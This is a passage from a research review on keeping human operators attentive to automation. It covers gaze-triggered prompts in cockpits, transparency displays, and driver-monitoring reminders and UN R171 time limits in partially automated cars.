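| Outside view | 0.7 | 60 s | 30 s | 0.35 |

The system would direct this pilot to the navigation display, although the pilot has ignored the systems display for much longer. The systems display cannot score above 0.4 on approach, so with a threshold of 0.5 a pilot could neglect it indefinitely without getting a prompt.

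The maximum times serve as a normative standard and vary greatly with the phase of flight. The limit for the primary flight display is ten seconds during take-off and two minutes during cruise. But all the figures came from one pilot's judgement, and Fortmann and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures would require more pilots. The limits also don't account for experience, so a pilot who knows the route well may get unnecessary reminders about the navigation display. Darkness in the cockpit can disrupt the eye tracker and cause false prompts.

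The planned evaluation would have 12 airline pilots deliberately neglect certain displays in a simulator. This could show whether the system detects neglect, but not whether its prompts help pilots who are behaving normally to monitor their displays better.

In 2014, Fortmann's group tested an earlier system with people supervising several drones on a simulated firefighting mission. Visual cues at the edge of attention continuously showed them how well they were monitoring, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The feedback improved their monitoring. The cues targeted looking, so showing that people also caught more failures would require a separate measurement.

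ICUa, an assistant built on the MATB, applies gaze-based help to the tasks used in complacency research. Prompts in these tasks would have to come much sooner than in A-PiMod, because a failed gauge resets after ten seconds.

### Displays that explain the automation

Transparency means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. It could make each look more useful, because operators would no longer have to work out the automation's state from other clues, but it also gives them more to read.

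In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested a transparent display with 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks on a version of the MATB. Automation could take over any of the four tasks when a computer model estimated that the workload was too high. In two blocks, an extra panel showed this estimate and the levels at which the automation would step in or hand a task back. In the other two, aviators saw only the automation's switches. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested each change or imposed it.

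Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made system monitoring worse, but their results do not clearly support this. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. The reported increase in workload comes from a combination of ten measures, which task performance strongly influenced. But the average scores in the report were better with the panel for both system monitoring (67.5 compared with 65.2) and multitasking. Either the table or the interpretation has the direction wrong, so the study does not establish whether the panel helped or harmed monitoring.

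The gaze results do not have this problem. With the panel visible, aviators looked back at the tracking task about 19% less often and at the fuel task about 12% less often. Some of those looks probably went to the panel instead. The panel did not reliably change how long aviators looked at a task while it was automated.

Having a choice about the automation made more difference to how aviators watched it. While the fuel task was automated, they spent about 26% of their looking time on it if the automation had imposed the change, and about 13% if they had agreed to it. Vogl and colleagues interpret the lower figure as well-placed trust, but a complacency researcher could interpret it as neglect. Without a normative rate, neither can show that the other is wrong. Some of the extra looking may have been of little use, because aviators could not take back a task when the automation imposed its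 changes.

Explaining individual recommendations has also had mixed results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people supervised a three-vehicle convoy while a software agent suggested route changes. Some suggestions were wrong, and accepting them was the main sign of complacency.

When people had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. Adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again. In the second experiment, people also had information about the suggested route, and the agent's reasoning made little difference, perhaps because they could judge the suggestions for themselves. Explanations may therefore help most when they supply something that operators cannot easily check. Wright and colleagues measured whether people rejected bad advice, but not whether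 they looked at the evidence against it.

### What extra looks cost

A remedy can make operators look more often and still leave them worse off, because every extra look takes time from something else. Suppose an operator using the MATB looks at the gauges at random times, once every 20 seconds on average. A prompt then appears whenever the gauges have gone unwatched for eight seconds, and the operator looks at them within one second. No gap between looks now lasts longer than nine seconds, so the share of ten-second failures during which the operator looks at the gauges rises from 39% to 100%.

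With the prompts, the operator looks about eight times a minute instead of three. If each look takes a second, the operator loses about 9% of the time available for other tasks. With two failures every ten minutes, the operator makes about 43 extra looks for each additional failure seen. With one failure every 30 minutes, the figure is about 260. If missing a failure were as bad as 50 extra looks, the prompts would be worth having at the higher failure rate but not at the lower one.

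Operators might also come to depend on the prompts. An operator who checked the gauges only when prompted would still look often enough while the system worked, but might not look at all if the eye tracker lost their gaze and the prompts stopped. Bainbridge raised the same problem with alarms, since somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails.

Two people can sometimes monitor a display better without looking at it more often in total. Mumaw and colleagues report that the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot tend to divide their gaze among the instruments in similar ways, and recommend that they complement each other instead. If each pilot looks at a display at random, every 20 seconds on average, at least one of them will look during 63% of ten-second failures. If they take turns, so that one of them looks every ten seconds, at least one will look during every such failure, with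 the same total number of looks.

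## Do attention reminders in cars keep drivers' eyes on the road?

Most cars with partial automation remind inattentive drivers to pay attention, so researchers can study these reminders in ordinary use. Drivers respond to the reminders, and within a month they learn to respond early enough to prevent the stronger warnings. There is much less evidence that the reminders make drivers watch the road more, partly because many of them are based on what drivers do with their hands.

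### What the sensors detect

A driver monitoring system uses a sensor to detect signs of inattention and responds with a series of warnings. Some cars use a sensor in the steering wheel to measure turning force (torque) or detect the touch of a hand. Others use a camera to estimate where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. According to the University of Leeds, hands-free systems in North America monitor drivers for inattention and prompt them to look back at the road.

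A torque sensor cannot detect whether a driver is looking away, because a driver can turn the wheel slightly without watching the road. The table shows how each kind of sensor would respond to three drivers.

| Driver | Torque sensor | Gaze camera |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the road with hands resting lightly on the wheel | Reminder | No reminder |
| Reads a phone and nudges the wheel with a knee | No reminder | Reminder |
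| Looks ahead while daydreaming, with one hand moving the wheel slightly | No reminder | No reminder |

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied a torque-based system in the 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. The warnings had four stages:

1. A message on the central screen asks the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel, and a blue light flashes. There is no sound.
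2. The light flashes faster, a picture of hands on the wheel turns red, and the car sounds a short tone.
3. The car sounds two short tones.
4. The tone becomes continuous, the car slows down, and the driver cannot use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip. This is called a lockout.

The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, though the car sometimes moved to the next stage sooner or skipped a stage.

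Many reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. This was true of 52% of the alerts that ended at the first stage and had video showing the driver's hands, and of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. The sensor does not register a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it.

In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial automation. They described the system switching itself off when it detected too little vigilance, and some said it had done so while they were supervising it. Nordhoff also cites research on drivers who manipulated the steering wheel to appear attentive.

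### A month with Tesla's reminders

Mueller's team lent the Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, and 98% of these ended at the first stage. The researchers coded video of each alert and the ten seconds before and after it.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | 4.2 | 1.5 |
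| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers got a first-stage alert about every three miles, but an escalated one only about every 670 miles. They had evidently learned how long they could wait before the warnings became unpleasant. In both weeks, they put a hand back on the wheel after about 2.8 seconds, but by the fourth they took their hands off again about a second sooner once an alert had ended.

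Drivers could stop an alert without looking at the road. They nudged the steering wheel in 66% of cases, occasionally with a knee or another part of the body, and in 14% they turned one of the scroll wheels on it.

Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder was nine percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent looking at the central screen, which showed their speed and the state of the automation, was eight points lower. Drivers therefore spent about as much time as before looking at the road and mirrors. They had learned to satisfy the reminder without watching the road more, and had replaced some of their looks at the screen with looks at their laps or the back seat.

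The reminder also briefly took drivers' eyes off the road, since a silent message on a central screen can only work if the driver looks at it. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and mirrors before a first-stage alert, and 56% during it. Looks at the screen rose from 12% to 32% during the alert. Afterwards, the share of time spent looking at the road and mirrors rose back to 74%. The average alert lasted three seconds, so each one reduced the time spent watching the road by about 0.6 seconds.

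Mueller and colleagues did not code whole trips, so they cannot show how much drivers looked away when no alert was near. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems left about a third of first-stage alerts without usable gaze data. The researchers also reported shares of time rather than the length of single glances. Every driver had the reminders, so the study cannot show how the same people would have behaved without them, and they might have looked away even more.

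### Other activities with a hand on the wheel

In the month-long Volvo trial, Reagan and colleagues recorded side activities separately from whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, so the trial shows more clearly what a driver can do while satisfying a torque sensor.

In group C's first two weeks, drivers using Pilot Assist had both hands off the wheel only 1.5% of the time, but were doing something else 31.8% of the time. Even if all the hands-off time fell within those activities, they spent at least 30% of their driving doing something else while still steering. (The researchers counted steering with a leg as hands on the wheel, because one driver did this repeatedly.)

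Group C's drivers did this even though a software update had given their cars the strongest reminders, with a red icon and tones that became more urgent as the warning continued. But the groups also differed in training and experience, so the trial cannot show that stronger warnings had no effect.

Groups A and B also differed from each other, although both had finished before the update to the warnings. In the last two weeks, group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5% at the start. Group B's drivers never had both hands off the wheel. With ten people in each group, one or two drivers' habits could easily outweigh the effect of a warning's design.

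In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if drivers learn from these systems that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. The Tesla results fit this explanation, since drivers spent nine percentage points more of their time around first-stage alerts on activities unrelated to driving in week 4 than in week 1.

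### Penalties for ignoring a warning

Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested attention reminders with 25 drivers in an advanced prototype with partial automation. Compliance with the car's prompts and alerts increased substantially when the design penalised drivers for not responding. Llaneras and colleagues concluded that such designs can help drivers stay attentive. But compliance is only indirect evidence of attention when a driver can comply with a brief action and then return to a phone.

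The Tesla lockouts also became rarer, falling from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three weeks. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and only three others had any. The decline therefore mostly reflects improvement by one very inattentive, high-risk driver and is weak evidence about drivers in general. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds after the lockout. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these drivers had not seen or understood the message.

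A car must also respond safely when a driver does not look up. Switching off the automation would return the steering to someone who isn't watching the road. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested this with 31 people in a desktop driving simulator. Participants had to change a CD at set moments, and an eye tracker recorded when they looked away from the screen.

In one condition, the car steered itself but returned control to the driver if the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds. In another, the driver steered and the automation took over if the driver looked away for that long. The car's largest deviation from the centre of the lane was greater when it returned control to a distracted driver than when it took control from one. Participants also preferred the automatic backup.

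Cabrall and colleagues told participants to look at the CD player, so the experiment shows the immediate danger of handing control back to the driver, but not whether people would look away less if they knew they could lose the automation. Mueller's team notes that most systems keep the car centred in its lane as they slow it down, which avoids this danger while still penalising the driver.

### Reminders and responses to failures

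Getting drivers to look up helps only if they then deal with what the automation has failed to do. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng at North Carolina State University tested conversational prompts about driving, which may direct drivers' thoughts as well as their eyes. Shipman (2025), in *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer*, reports that the prompts helped drivers take over. In the study, they did not help drivers absorbed in a demanding task unrelated to driving, who probably need a reminder most.

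The test-track experiments in which drivers hit an object they were looking at also included reminders to watch the road. A reminder can therefore get drivers to look at the road and still leave them waiting for the car to brake.

### The UN's time limits

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains the main international rules for partial automation, and the EU and other countries use it to approve new vehicles. It requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the original text allows at most the following times from the moment the driver looks away.

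| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Instruct the driver to take control |
| 18 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

The later times are sums of the maximum delays between stages, so a car may act sooner. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres before it must give the first request and 550 metres before it must begin to stop. If a driver causes more than one such stop, the manufacturer must make the system unavailable for the rest of the trip.

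Under these rules, looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road, but a driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. If the rules limited only the length of each look away and each look back, a driver could keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds without ever receiving a request. The driver would be looking away 96% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to address repeated looks away, for example by demanding longer looks back, but lets them choose the method.

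The five-second limit is more lenient than some thresholds from research. A rapid literature review for the European Commission found one proposed threshold for the total time a driver's eyes are off the road, which was more than two seconds in any six. It also found conflicting limits of 15 and 20 seconds for the total time spent looking at a distracting task. The review recommended more research before anyone relied on these figures.

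Later amendments let cars do more. The first set provided for cars that start manoeuvres themselves or omit requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. That set took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Without requests to hold the wheel, monitoring depends much more on the camera.

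GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that countries adopted a second set of amendments in June 2026. It extends car-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and strengthens driver monitoring. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each set added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and car-initiated manoeuvres would make partial automation too similar to full automated driving.

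Regulators are still debating how to count glances. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would add a three-second limit to the rules on looks at the dashboard. It would also require assessing changes in gaze direction, which could help identify a driver who keeps looking back and forth.

### Investigations, recalls and ratings in the United States

U.S. crash investigations have drawn attention to the weakness of steering-wheel sensors. After a Tesla using Autopilot collided with a truck in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended better ways to sense how engaged a driver is. Cabrall and colleagues quote the recommendation. Reagan's team cites NTSB reports from 2017 and 2020 on several crashes in which inattention during partial automation played a major role.

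In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more controls and alerts. The following April, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

Mueller and colleagues noted in 2024 that NHTSA's guidance on the design of driver assistance displays was almost a decade old. By then, IIHS had begun rating the safeguards in partial automation to encourage manufacturers to improve them. Its first ratings, published in March 2024, were poor for 11 of 14 systems, marginal for two and acceptable for one. These ratings assess a car's design, so they are not evidence that drivers of better-rated cars watch the road more.

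### Can a time limit make drivers attentive?

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* against relying on gaze, because a driver who looks at the road may not be mentally ready to act. The UN regulation supports part of this objection, stating that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. A fixed limit also does not account for traffic, unlike standards based on what a driver needs to know in each situation. Looking away for five seconds may do no harm on an empty motorway but could cause a crash in a queue.

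Supporters of a limit can reply that drivers cannot respond to a hazard they have not seen, however well they understand the automation. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates cars that steer themselves, so its figure may not apply to partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane during most long glances. But when the automation fails silently, a driver who is looking away has less time to notice.

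This reply supports a stricter limit than the UN's original one. In the earlier example, where a driver must see a hazard within two seconds, a 4.8-second glance left the driver exposed for 2.8 seconds. A car with a five-second limit need not respond to that glance. If the car gave its first request after two seconds, the driver could look up before most of that exposure occurred.

A stricter limit would also produce many more reminders. In Morando's data from Tesla drivers, 22% of glances at the lap or centre stack lasted longer than two seconds and would trigger a reminder. Drivers might then make shorter glances, or they might learn to look up briefly and back down, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. To find out which, researchers would have to give similar drivers different limits, record their gaze throughout each trip, and test how they respond when the automation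 fails.
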